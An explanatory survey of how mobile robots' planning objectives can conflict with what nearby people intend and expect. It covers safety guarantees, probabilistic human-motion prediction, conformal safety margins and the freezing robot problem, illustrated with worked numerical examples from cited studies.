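# When a robot's planning objective conflicts with what people nearby intend and expect

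## How a robot's aims come apart from what people intend and expect

Mobile robots carry medicines and linen through hospitals, deliver meals along city pavements and move goods in warehouses. Other robots are arms that work at a bench next to a person, or cars in ordinary traffic. All of them work in spaces where people are busy with their own tasks. Social robot navigation is the study of how a robot should travel among people, and is part of the field of human-robot interaction.

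A robot's planning objective is a quantity its designers choose for it to minimise, such as travel time plus a penalty for coming too near people. The robot's software searches for the movement that makes this quantity smallest. Engineers also call the objective a cost function, or a reward function when larger values are better. A person nearby has an intent, which is what they are trying to do, and an expectation, which is what they believe the robot will do next. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), a paper on planning for robot cars, says that being both safe and efficient is difficult because the robot's planning objective may be "at odds with the human's own intent and expectations".

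### Planning a few seconds at a time

Robots commonly apply a planning objective through receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control. The robot measures its own position and those of the people nearby, then predicts where the people will be over the next few seconds. It uses the objective and that prediction to score many possible movements of its own, and carries out only the first step of the best-scoring one. Then it measures and plans again, so it can quickly correct an error in the previous plan.

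Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, used a typical objective for a robot that shared a small workspace with two people. At each future moment the cost is

cost = a × (distance to the robot's goal)² + b × (intrusion on personal space)² + c × (contact with the boundary)

The middle term adds up the squared intrusions on every person present. The last term is 1 if any part of the robot would leave the workspace and 0 otherwise; in a cluttered room, contact with obstacles would be counted the same way. The planner adds up this cost over the whole horizon and looks for the controls that minimize the total, subject to two constraints. The robot can move only as its motors and wheels allow, and the planner must assume that people will be where a prediction model puts them, given everyone's recent movements.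 In this case, the model used the last 3.2 seconds of movement to predict the next 4.8. The planner ran at least eight times a second, comparing 2,000 candidate movements each time.

Designers choose the weights a, b and c. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) would add terms for qualities such as comfort and politeness, and set the weights according to context. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight, and a robot in a narrow corridor may have to come closer to people than it would elsewhere. *TRACER* (2026), a method for steering several robots at once, includes a term for the unnecessary movement that the robots impose on people.

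The model used to predict people's movement matters as much as the weights. The simplest model assumes that each person will stay still. Another common model assumes that each person will keep the same speed and direction, whatever the robot does. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) instead makes each person's movement also depend on the robot's, so the planner can account for how people will react to each option. This is more realistic, but it requires a believable model of people's reactions and a planner fast enough to use it.

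### Three sources of conflict

Conflict can arise when a robot's objective leaves out what people are trying to do. The formula above includes only the robot's goal and treats people as positions to keep away from. It therefore adds no penalty for a plan that blocks the table where someone needs to work, as long as the robot keeps its distance.

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul walking alongside commercial delivery robots. Pedestrians consistently had to give way and make the detours, whatever the robots' software was minimising. The robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone, and often sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking to pass. An artist in the design workshops of *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) remembered an "instant dislike" of a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement and left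 no way round except over the grass.

The omission can also be in the software that decides when to send a robot out. Hospital delivery robots need staff to load them and to receive what they bring. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated a dispatcher using 33,079 transport requests from a university hospital. One version minimised lateness and had no term in its objective for interrupting people. Under it, 46% of robot missions began when none of the hospital's transporters, the staff who carry items by hand, was free to help, compared with 18% when robots were assigned at random. A rule that sent a robot only if idle workers could serve it halved the calls on staff and made deliveries less late, though mostly because it sent fewer robots. The service times in the simulation are assumptions, so the percentages are rough estimates at best.

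A robot can also conflict with people because its model of them is wrong, however considerate its objective is. Stratton and colleagues point out that if the model underestimates how fast someone is walking, the planner may wrongly calculate that the robot has time to cross in front of them, and the robot ends up in the way. The model may also lack the person's destination. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) tested this case with a person who walked to two destinations in the robot's model and then back to the start, which was not in the model, so the model treated the walk back as irrational.

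A robot's planner may also wrongly assume that people are watching out for themselves. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) gives the example of someone who pays less attention than usual near a self-driving car because they assume the car will take care of safety. Guarding against such inattention can make the robot less efficient.

People's expectations of a robot can be wrong even when it is working as designed. In *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) studied the basement of a Danish hospital where robots towed heavy carts for the kitchen. The hospital had marked robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to keep to them. The robots left the lanes to get around trucks, cyclists, pedestrians and things left on the floor, and they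 stopped whenever their sensors detected something too close. The stops were meant to prevent harm, but staff did not see them that way and found them maddening.

Eight of the 16 kitchen workers had started doing some of the robots' jobs themselves. Porters, who got no benefit from the robots and could hardly pass them in the narrow hallways, sometimes switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. People adjusted to the robots in both places, even though the Danish robots stopped for people and the Seoul robots mostly did not.

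Misreadings also matter in encounters that last only a few seconds. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, note that pedestrians may hesitate or yield needlessly when they find a robot's movement hard to interpret. A pause is especially ambiguous. It may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or a fault, according to Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. Researchers distinguish legibility from predictability. Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movement, and predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

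### What counts as safe, and efficient for whom

Safety here means avoiding collision and injury. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, which requires the robot and its surroundings to stay out of a set of unsafe physical states. For two cars on a highway, Hu and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the cars are both less than 5.5 m apart lengthwise and less than 2 m apart sideways, or if the robot car has left the road.

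A planner can treat such a set as one more penalty to weigh against time. Hu and colleagues argue that safety can then fail when a person does something to which the model assigns a very low probability. Alternatively, a separate safety controller can override the planner whenever an unsafe state is imminent. This protects against unlikely movements, but the controller typically doesn't account for travel time, comfort or energy, so frequent overrides make the robot slow and jerky.

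How safe people feel near a robot is a separate quantity from how safe they are. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) calls it perceived physical safety, and researchers measure it with questionnaires or signs of stress such as changes in heart rate and skin conductance. Pandey and colleagues tried to connect the two with a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They take the distance between person and robot, subtract the robot's stopping distance and a minimum gap (such as 0.46 m), divide by the range over which distance matters (up to about 3.7 m), and raise the result to a power ρ that they fit to each person's own ratings. For a person and a robot standing still 2 m apart, the score is about 0.48 if ρ is 1. In the same physical situation, it is 0.23 for a warier person with a ρ of 2 and 0.69 for a more relaxed person with a ρ of 0.5.

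Nor does familiarity always help. In their simulated rescue, participants whom the robot carried felt less safe with repeated trials.

Efficiency is how quickly and directly a task gets done, and it has to be defined for a particular robot, person or team. Stratton and colleagues count the goals that the robot reaches per second, do the same for each person, and average the two to get the team's efficiency. This average can rise even when a person becomes less efficient. For example, if a robot went from 0.04 to 0.08 goals per second while the person beside it fell from 0.10 to 0.08, the team's average would rise from 0.07 to 0.08, although the person would be a fifth less productive.

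People can also like a robot better without travelling more efficiently around it. *Look Further* (2026), a study of a delivery robot for residential buildings, compared each participant's travel time with their normal walking speed. In head-on meetings, a robot that could detect people from further away made a better impression than the alternatives, but participants did not reach their destinations any sooner.

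### A nurse, a robot and a door

Suppose a hospital delivery robot and a nurse are approaching each other in a corridor 2 m wide. They are 8 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, so they will meet in 4 seconds. (This speed is about right for a hospital. In Siwek and Świetlicka's model, people walk at 72 m a minute and robots drive at 54, a combined 2.1 m/s.) The nurse intends to turn into a door on the robot's side of the corridor.

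Suppose the robot plans to minimize the seconds of delay to its own delivery plus w times the shortfall in clearance, in metres. The weight w is the number of seconds the designers would give up to avoid one metre of shortfall. If the robot drives on past the nurse, it loses no time, but the gap is 0.4 m narrower than the designers specified. If it stops and waits, it loses 5 seconds and there is no shortfall.

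| Weight | Cost of passing | Cost of stopping | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 5 | 0 + 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Pass |
| w = 20 | 0 + 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Stop |

The robot's choice changes at w = 12.5, where the penalties for the shortfall and the wait are equal. Designers can trade clearance against delivery time by setting the weight above or below that value, but the sum has no term for the door. At the low weight, the robot drives through the space the nurse needs to cross, while at the high weight it stops, quite possibly in front of the door, where the penalty for stopping is the same 5 as anywhere else.

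Suppose the designers add a term for the nurse's delay to the robot's objective. This has no effect as long as the prediction model predicts that the nurse will walk straight on, because neither option delays the nurse in that prediction. A better model that predicts the turn is not enough without the extra term, because the planner could use the forecast to get the robot past the door first. Even with both changes, the nurse may see the robot slow down, take this as an invitation to cross, and step out just as the robot moves off.

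Replanning can also make the robot alternate between passing and stopping. With w at 20, its choice changes at a shortfall of 0.25 m, so it can switch from one plan to the next if the nurse's path wavers by a few centimetres around that point. Researchers use the term "freezing robot problem" for cases where a robot dithers or stops because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe.

### Five views and three questions

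Researchers have taken five broad views of how to reconcile a robot's objective with the people around it. One is that safety must not depend on people's cooperation, so the robot should always be able to avoid a collision, even when someone does something its model did not predict. Another is that robots should plan on people making room, since pedestrians routinely cooperate to avoid each other and a robot that ignores this will get stuck. Some researchers want robots to choose movements partly for the responses they will cause in people. Others emphasize moving in ways that make it clear what the robot is about to do. The fifth view is that the problem is the objective itself, and that robots should learn or ask what people want.

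These views differ on whether a robot can predict the people around it and count on them to cooperate, whether making a robot safer must make it less efficient, and whether a robot should give way or keep going when it and a person need the same space at the same moment.

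## The view that safety must not depend on people's cooperation

On this view, a robot making a delivery in a hospital is solely responsible for avoiding collisions, because the people walking down the corridor have not agreed to help it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues took this position in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They argued that the robot must keep a safe distance at all times because the person expects the robot to avoid them.

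The main argument is that a robot can't count on anyone noticing it. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* compares the problem to driving past children at play. Drivers slow down for children, though not for adults, because a child may run into the street without looking. People with visual impairments may also not notice a robot, and others may see it but be unwilling to move. Even an attentive adult may be doing something the robot's software does not cover, such as looking for a lost object or pacing during a phone call. A planner that relied on any of these people to step aside could cause a collision. The robot can still use the extra room if they do step aside.

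### Everywhere a person could be

The strictest way to apply this view is to compute a forward reachable set, which contains every position a person could occupy after t seconds, whatever they choose to do. For someone who can turn instantly and move at up to v metres per second, the set is a circle of radius v × t around their current position. If the robot stays outside the circle at every moment of its plan, nothing the person does can cause a collision, provided they move no faster than v.

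However, the circle's area grows with the square of the time. Fisac and colleagues used a room 3.66 m square and a walking speed of about 1 m/s. For a person who starts in the middle of the room, the circle grows as follows.

| Seconds ahead | Radius of the circle | Share of the room inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 6% |
| 1 | 1 m | 23% |
| 1.83 | 1.83 m | 79% |
| 2.6 | 2.6 m | 100% |

Their robot was a small quadcopter that planned to fly at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction, so it could move about 0.65 m along one wall in the 2.6 seconds the circle took to fill the room. After that, no position in the room was guaranteed to be safe. Flying higher would not help, because their definition of a collision covered a 0.3 m square around the person at every altitude. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, notes that the reachable set is often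 so large that no path to the goal is guaranteed to be safe.

A forward reachable set also ignores the robot's ability to react. Engineers can instead compute a backward reachable tube, which is the set of all situations from which the robot could not avoid a collision, even with its best manoeuvre, if the person were trying to cause one. This is less restrictive because the robot doesn't have to take evasive action until it reaches the edge of the tube. However, it treats everyone nearby as if they were trying to cause a collision. In Bajcsy's simulations of a robot car merging near a human driver, a safety monitor based on the full tube made the car swerve needlessly and abandon the merge, even though the simulated driver tended to cooperate.

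### The noisily rational choice model

Fisac and colleagues wanted their planner to consider how likely a person is to be in each place, as well as whether the person could get there. To estimate this likelihood, they used a noisily rational choice model of people's movements, in which people usually take the action that best serves their goal but sometimes take another.

Each possible action u has a value Q(u). For someone walking to a destination that the robot has in its model, Q is minus the length of the next step, minus the distance that would remain after it. A step straight towards the destination therefore has the highest value for its length. The probability of each action is

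P(u) = e^(β × Q(u)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × Q) over all the available actions)

The number β controls how strongly the prediction favours the better actions. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the probability of the best action approaches 100%.

Suppose a person can step half a metre either straight towards their destination or straight away from it. The second step would leave them 1 m further away than the first, so the values of the two steps differ by 1. The probability that the person steps towards the destination is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β)), which is 50% for β = 0 and 99.3% for β = 5.

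Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues reinterpreted it as model confidence, so that a low β is a sign that the model is missing something. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only to a robot whose map lacks the spill.

### Updating model confidence

The planner keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule every time it observes the person move. The new probability of each β is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed movement under that β.

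To see how quickly this works, suppose the planner considers only β = 0 and β = 5, starts with equal belief in the two, and then sees the person step away from the destination. Under β = 0 that step had a probability of 50%, and under β = 5 it had 0.67%. The new belief in β = 5 is

(0.5 × 0.0067) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0067 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.3%

Before this step, the planner gave a 75% chance (the average of 50% and 99.3%) that the next step would be towards the destination. Immediately afterwards, it gives 51%, which is close to even odds.

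Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls. A step towards the destination would have raised the belief in β = 5 from 50% only to 67%, because that step also had a 50% chance under β = 0. Starting from 1.3%, the person would have to take seven steps towards the destination before the belief passed 50% again. This asymmetry suits a planner meant to be cautious. The real system reduces it slightly by moving the probabilities part of the way back towards their starting values between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

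The planner predicts several seconds ahead by applying the choice model repeatedly. It calculates the probability of each position after one step, then of each position that could follow from those, and adds up the probabilities of all the routes that lead to the same place. A high β concentrates the probability in a narrow band toward the destination, while a low β spreads it over much of the reachable circle, so the robot has to give the person more room. The planner can do the same for several possible destinations at once.

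### A 1% limit on collisions

Given this forecast, the planner looks for the quickest and shortest path on which the probability of a collision, at any time up to the end of the plan, is at most 1%. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. Fisac and colleagues leave the figure to a system's designers or operators. With a limit of zero, the robot would have to avoid the entire reachable set, as in the strict version of the view, because the choice model gives every possible step some probability.

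The quadcopter will not follow its planned path exactly, either. A method called FaSTrack precomputes a box around the planned position that the quadcopter cannot leave, even in the worst wind the designers allowed for. The planner enlarges the collision area by this box and adds up the probability that the person will be inside the enlarged area. The calculation covers the worst case for the quadcopter, which has well-understood physics, but uses probabilities for the person.

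Calculating the exact probability of a collision over a whole path would take too long, so the planner uses the highest probability at any single moment instead. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. If there were five moments with a 0.8% risk each, the planner would count the path as 0.8%, although the true figure could be as high as 4%. Treating the moments as independent would be far too pessimistic, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. Under that assumption, 100 moments at 0.8% would come to 55%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning, which lets the robot change course if the risk goes up.

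Replanning also matters because a percentage limit can become easier to meet as the forecast gets vaguer. Suppose a person is equally likely to be anywhere in a hall 10 m square. The probability that they are in any particular 0.6 m square is only 0.36%, so a planner with a 1% limit would accept every point in the hall. Similarly, in Bajcsy's analysis, the share of the reachable circle in which any position has a probability above 1% shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. A 1% limit is therefore weak protection in the distant part of a plan, and most of the safety comes from checking again before the robot gets there.

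### What happened in the quadcopter tests

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed each walk in a simulation where a quadcopter crossed the same space, and compared their adaptive planner with two others. One fixed β at 0.05 (very low confidence) and the other at 10 (very high confidence).

In the first setting, people walked straight to a destination in the robot's model, and the three planners did about equally well. In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that the model didn't include. The adaptive planner almost always kept the quadcopter at a safe distance, while the other two let it get closer. The adaptive planner also reached its goal sooner. In the third, people finished by walking back to the start, which was not a destination in the model. All three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds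 sooner.

Surprisingly, keeping confidence permanently low was no safer here than being cautious only when the person did something unexpected. The weakness of the percentage limit may be part of the reason, since a very low β spreads the forecast thinly.

The tests evaluate the planner fairly on its own assumptions, because people in a recording can't cooperate with the robot. For the same reason, the tests can't measure how much time the robot would have saved by counting on people to make room. The researchers also used a motion-capture system to measure people's positions about 235 times a second, whereas a delivery robot would have to rely on its own sensors. They also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured comparison.

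### When the model is wrong in a misleading way

A robot's model of a person can be wrong and still fit the person's movements fairly well. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot whose model contained two possible destinations for a person, who instead walked to a point midway between them. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the path straight ahead, and the robot and the person collided.

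The alternative uses the model only to rule out actions the person is unlikely to take. It discards any action whose probability is below a threshold, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes the set of positions the person could reach through them. Walking straight ahead was probable enough to be kept, so the robot went around the person, both in simulation and in a test with a small wheeled robot. The set was also much smaller than the full reachable circle, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only if the person never takes a discarded action.

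The same calculation shows how long a robot should remain cautious. In one example, the robot initially assigns a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when the person actually means to walk straight ahead. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds of observation to assign a 90% probability to the correct intention. It takes longest when the person keeps veering off by 15 degrees, which is just likely enough to count as walking straight. A planner could guard against both possibilities for 11.2 seconds and then drop the extra caution.

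*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) combines this idea with model confidence. When confidence is high, the reachable set includes only the movements that the model predicts. As confidence falls, the set grows to include a wider range of movements.

### Setting the margin from past errors

All of these methods need a model of what people want, whereas conformal prediction needs only a record of a predictor's past errors. In the simplest version, engineers collect many prediction errors, find the distance that 95% of them fall within, and add that distance to the robot's clearance. This works for any predictor, including a neural network whose errors don't follow a simple formula, as long as future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

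Conformal risk control is a more general method that can limit both the frequency and the average size of errors beyond the margin. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a safety filter, software that changes a robot's intended movement as little as possible while meeting a safety condition.

Their condition starts from h = d² − 1, where d is the distance in metres between robot and person. This is negative whenever the robot is inside a safety radius of 1 m. The filter requires that

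(rate of change of h) + h ≥ λ

where λ is the safety margin. With no margin, this lets the robot approach quickly from far away but forces it to slow down near the radius. At 2 m, for example, h is 3 and falls by 4 per second for each 1 m/s of closing speed, so the two can close at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.2 m the limit is only 0.18 m/s. (Both figures leave out a small allowance for the time between control updates.) A margin of 1 would lower the limit at 2 m from 0.75 to 0.5 m/s.

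The filter needs the margin because the closing speed depends on what the person does next, which the filter can only predict. Gonzales and colleagues simulated many encounters and compared the predicted value of the left-hand side with its true value. The loss for each prediction is the amount by which the error exceeds λ, or zero if it does not. They chose the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss, plus a correction for the limited amount of data, below a target α. They then trained a small neural network to estimate the right margin at each moment of a new encounter from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them and similar information.

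The guarantee follows in two steps. First, the expected loss on a new prediction is at most α, plus a term for how much the pattern of errors has drifted. That term is hard to calculate but should be small if change is gradual. Second, by Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average α can exceed α/γ at most a fraction γ of the time. So if the filter adds α/γ to the margin, a robot now outside the safety radius will still be outside it at the next time step with probability at least 1 − γ. With α = 0.01 and no drift, 95% safety requires an extra margin of 0.2, and 99% requires an extra margin of 1. At 2 m, the margin of 1 alone would reduce the permitted closing speed by a third.

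Gonzales and colleagues tested the filter in 500 simulated runs through crowds, using a model of pedestrians trained on recordings of real ones.

| Safety filter | Collisions | Runs with a safety violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented most of the collisions but moderately reduced the number of completed trips. The fixed margin prevented fewer collisions and reduced completed trips more. In a separate test with one person approaching head-on, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot reached its goal in only 14 of 100 runs, compared with 78 for the adaptive margin.

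The robot broke the safety condition in more than half of the adaptive filter's runs, though these violations did not necessarily involve touching anyone. Gonzales and colleagues observe that the robot sometimes entered the safety radius and then recovered, and they leave a stronger guarantee for those moments to future work. The existing guarantee assumes that the robot starts outside the radius, and it covers only one time step, which was a tenth of a second in the head-on test. Even if the filter achieved 99% safety at every step, the chance of at least one violation in that test's 80 steps would be 55% if the steps were independent. In practice the filter also missed its 99% target, because the neural network's estimates of the margin are imperfect.

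A better-shaped margin can recover some of the lost space. When errors in predicting a pedestrian's position are much larger in one direction than another, a circle that covers the largest errors also blocks a lot of space where the person is unlikely to be. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) used ellipses instead, which reduced the area by 60% and contained the person's true position slightly more often.

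Their method also adjusts the size of the ellipse as the robot travels. For example, if the target is to miss 10% of the time and the adjustment rate is 10 cm, each miss enlarges the margin by 9 cm and each success shrinks it by 1 cm, so the margin settles where about one prediction in ten misses. When simulated crowds moved differently from those in training, the robot's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than that of the leading alternatives. Part of this improvement may come from the training, which put extra weight on the worst runs.

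### People who pay the robot no attention

Unlike these planners, the one in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* tries to work out whether a person has noticed the robot. It uses two models of the same person. The "unconcerned" person only wants to reach a goal without too much effort, while the "concerned" person also wants to keep away from the robot.

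The robot compares each observed movement with the two models. It divides the person's options into 25 velocities, from standing still to running in any direction. Each model assigns half of the probability to the movement it predicts and spreads the other half evenly over all 25, in case the person does something random. The predicted movement has a probability of 52%, and each of the others has 2%. If the robot starts with both models equally likely, and the person then makes a movement that only the unconcerned model predicts, the probability that they are unconcerned rises to 52 ÷ (52 + 2), or 96%. If both models predict the same movement, as they may when the robot is far away, the observation doesn't change the probability of either model.

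In a laboratory test, a person and a slow wheeled robot moved towards each other, with a 5% limit on the probability of a collision. The robot worked out which kind of person it was facing. Its score on the researchers' measure of deviation from the shortest path was 62% higher for the unconcerned person. This is a rough estimate of how much more the robot deviates when it has to do all of the avoiding, although it comes from a single scenario.

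The planner also departs partly from the strict view, since it relies on people's help once they seem to be giving it. The danger is that an attentive person may stop paying attention. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that someone is concerned, and they then look down at their phone and make a movement that only the unconcerned model predicts. The robot would still be 79% sure that they were concerned, falling to 13% after a second such movement. The laboratory system updates twice per second, so the mistake would last about a second, which matters little for a robot moving at 0.1 m/s but much more for a car.

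### Guarantees that fail and robots that stop

One of critics' two main complaints about this approach is that each guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that safety guarantees depend on an accurate model, sensors that can detect what matters, fast enough computation and a robot physically able to carry out the correction. Conformal methods assume less about people, but they still assume that the future will resemble the data.

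A robot can break that assumption by its own behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins changes how the agents act, which can change the errors and invalidate the original guarantee. Similarly, if a robot hangs back because its margin has grown, pedestrians may walk differently around it, and the old record of errors would no longer apply.

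Bajcsy adds that even a perfect safety guarantee for one plan would not ensure that a safe plan exists later. A robot could follow a safe path into a narrow gap, and people could block both ends before it replans.

The other complaint is that caution can stop the robot altogether, which is called the freezing robot problem. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving against a flow of eight pedestrians, using an existing planner that treated conformal margins as hard limits. The robot had few collisions, but it took an average of 102 seconds to cross a 10 m area and never reached the goal within the time allowed.

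Defenders of the approach can reply that much of this stopping comes from how planners use the margins. Guo and colleagues' planner first looks for an efficient path, counting any breach of the margins as a penalty that progress can outweigh. It then checks the whole path against the margins as strict limits. If the path fails, the planner checks a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down, or braking while turning. If those all fail, the robot brakes.

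In the same flow of eight pedestrians, this planner took 39 seconds and reached the goal in nine of ten runs, with no collisions. Across all the crowds tested, with up to 12 people, it succeeded in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. There were only ten runs for each type of crowd, so 10% is a single collision. In one comparison, the checking step added only about 2 seconds to a 27-second trip and increased the average closest distance to a person from 0.52 to 0.56 m.

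The reply to the complaint about models is to say openly when the guarantee does not apply. Guo and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of moments at which the robot is too close to someone is at most

(the target miss rate) + (the share of moments with a person the robot failed to track) + (the share of moments when no action passed the check)

If the target is 5%, the robot loses track of someone 2% of the time, and nothing passes the check 8% of the time, the bound is their sum, 15%. Reporting this bound is more honest than promising 95%. But the last two rates are likely to be highest in dense crowds, where people most need the protection.

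Bajcsy's monitor for robot cars ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under a model of the other driver, which lets the car merge when that driver is making room. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the monitor falls back to guarding against everything they could physically do. The strict view therefore applies only as a last resort and doesn't restrict the car on every trip. The monitor still needs some evidence before it switches, so it could react too late to a driver who cooperates until the last moment and then accelerates.

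Braking cannot prevent every collision, since a robot needs time to stop and a person can walk into one that is standing still. For such cases, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend smooth shapes, low inertia and soft, energy-absorbing bodies, which can make an impact less severe when the software fails to prevent it.

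## The view that robots should plan on people making room

Two pedestrians who meet in a narrow passage usually each move over a little, and neither has to stop. Some researchers want robots to plan on a similar cooperation assumption, that people will help avoid collisions with the robot. Trautman and Krause (2010) made the main argument for it in *Unfreezing the robot*. They argued that if a planner predicts each person's path independently of the robot's, the robot will stop or make needless detours once a crowd is dense enough, which is called the freezing robot problem.

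The detours can themselves be dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a robot in a cafeteria that hit a wall while trying to make way for people, who were walking between one another without difficulty.

### How the safe paths disappear

Suppose three people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 m wide. Each person is 0.5 m wide and the outer two keep close to the walls, leaving two 1.25 m gaps. The robot needs 0.6 m to get through.

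A forecast of where these people will be becomes less certain further into the future, because standard predictors add uncertainty at every step and have no new measurements to reduce it. Suppose the standard deviation of each person's sideways position grows by 0.1 m per second, and the planner avoids everything within two standard deviations of a person. The usable part of each gap then shrinks by 0.4 m for every second of the forecast. If the people are 3 seconds away, only 0.05 m of the 1.25 m gap is usable. The usable part would be wide enough again once they were about 1.6 seconds away, but by then the robot might have stopped or turned aside.

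Before 2010, researchers mostly tried to fix this problem by predicting each person's movements more accurately or by holding the forecast's uncertainty at a low value. That works for three people but not for five.

| People abreast | Actual gap | Gap in a forecast 3 s ahead | Sidestep needed from each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 m | 0.05 m | None |
| 4 | 0.67 m | None | None |
| 5 | 0.38 m | None | 11 cm |

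With five people abreast, the robot has no gap wide enough to pass through, even if its planner forecasts each person's path perfectly. Yet the corridor has 1.5 m of free width in total, and the robot could pass if the people on either side of one gap each moved over 11 cm. The planner can't find this path because its forecast stays the same whatever the robot does.

Trautman proves a general version, in which the planner scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions and picks the path with the lowest score. If the planner has perfect forecasts, the people's paths are fixed lines across a fixed area. Each extra person takes up more of that area, so even the best path's score rises without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty spreads each person over more of the floor, which can only raise the score. Frequent replanning does not remove the problem, since every new plan starts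 from the same kind of forecast.

The proof does not give the density at which a robot will freeze, and Trautman accepts that better individual predictions are enough in sparser crowds. The "perfect" forecast is also limited, because it leaves out how people would respond to the robot. Still, the conclusion has been influential. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats both steps of the argument and treats a model of joint collision avoidance as necessary for moving through dense crowds.

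### Interacting Gaussian processes

To include people's reactions in the forecast, Trautman and Krause modelled the robot as one more pedestrian and forecast everyone's paths together. Trautman rejects the alternative of assuming that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it treats the crowd as something the robot controls and would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot.

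The planner starts with a separate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths, for each person and for the robot. The settings of these distributions come from recorded walks, so the most probable paths are fairly straight, curve gently and continue the movement observed so far. The planner can include a destination by treating it as a measurement of the person's position at the end of the path.

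The planner then multiplies the separate distributions together, along with a term that makes close approaches unlikely:

p(f<sup>R</sup>, f | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f<sup>R</sup>, f) × p(f<sup>R</sup> | z<sup>R</sup>) × p(f<sup>1</sup> | z<sup>1</sup>) × … × p(f<sup>n</sup> | z<sup>n</sup>)

Here f<sup>R</sup> is the robot's path, f<sup>1</sup> to f<sup>n</sup> are the paths of the n people, and f is all the people's paths. The measurements so far are z, which includes z<sup>R</sup> for the robot and z<sup>1</sup> for the first person. The left-hand side is the probability of one complete joint outcome, given the measurements. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

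The interaction term ψ has one factor for every pair (including pairs of people) at every future moment:

1 − α × e^(−d² ÷ 2h²)

The distance between the two at that moment is d. How far apart they must be before the term stops mattering depends on h, which Trautman set to the closest that pedestrians came to each other. The strength of the effect depends on α, which he set between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99 and h at 0.5 m, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 when they are 0.5 m apart and 0.87 when they are 1 m apart.

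To see why this leads to cooperation, suppose a robot and a person are heading straight for each other. Each one's sideways offset from its straight course when they meet has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The table compares three outcomes at that moment, giving an undisturbed straight path a weight of 1.

| Outcome | Robot's path | Person's path | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves aside | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
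| Robot moves 0.8 m | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Each moves 0.4 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The robot and the person both stepping aside is almost twice as probable as the robot moving the whole distance, because two small sidesteps are more likely than one large one. The planner picks the most probable joint outcome, so the robot moves 0.4 m and leaves the other 0.4 m to the person.

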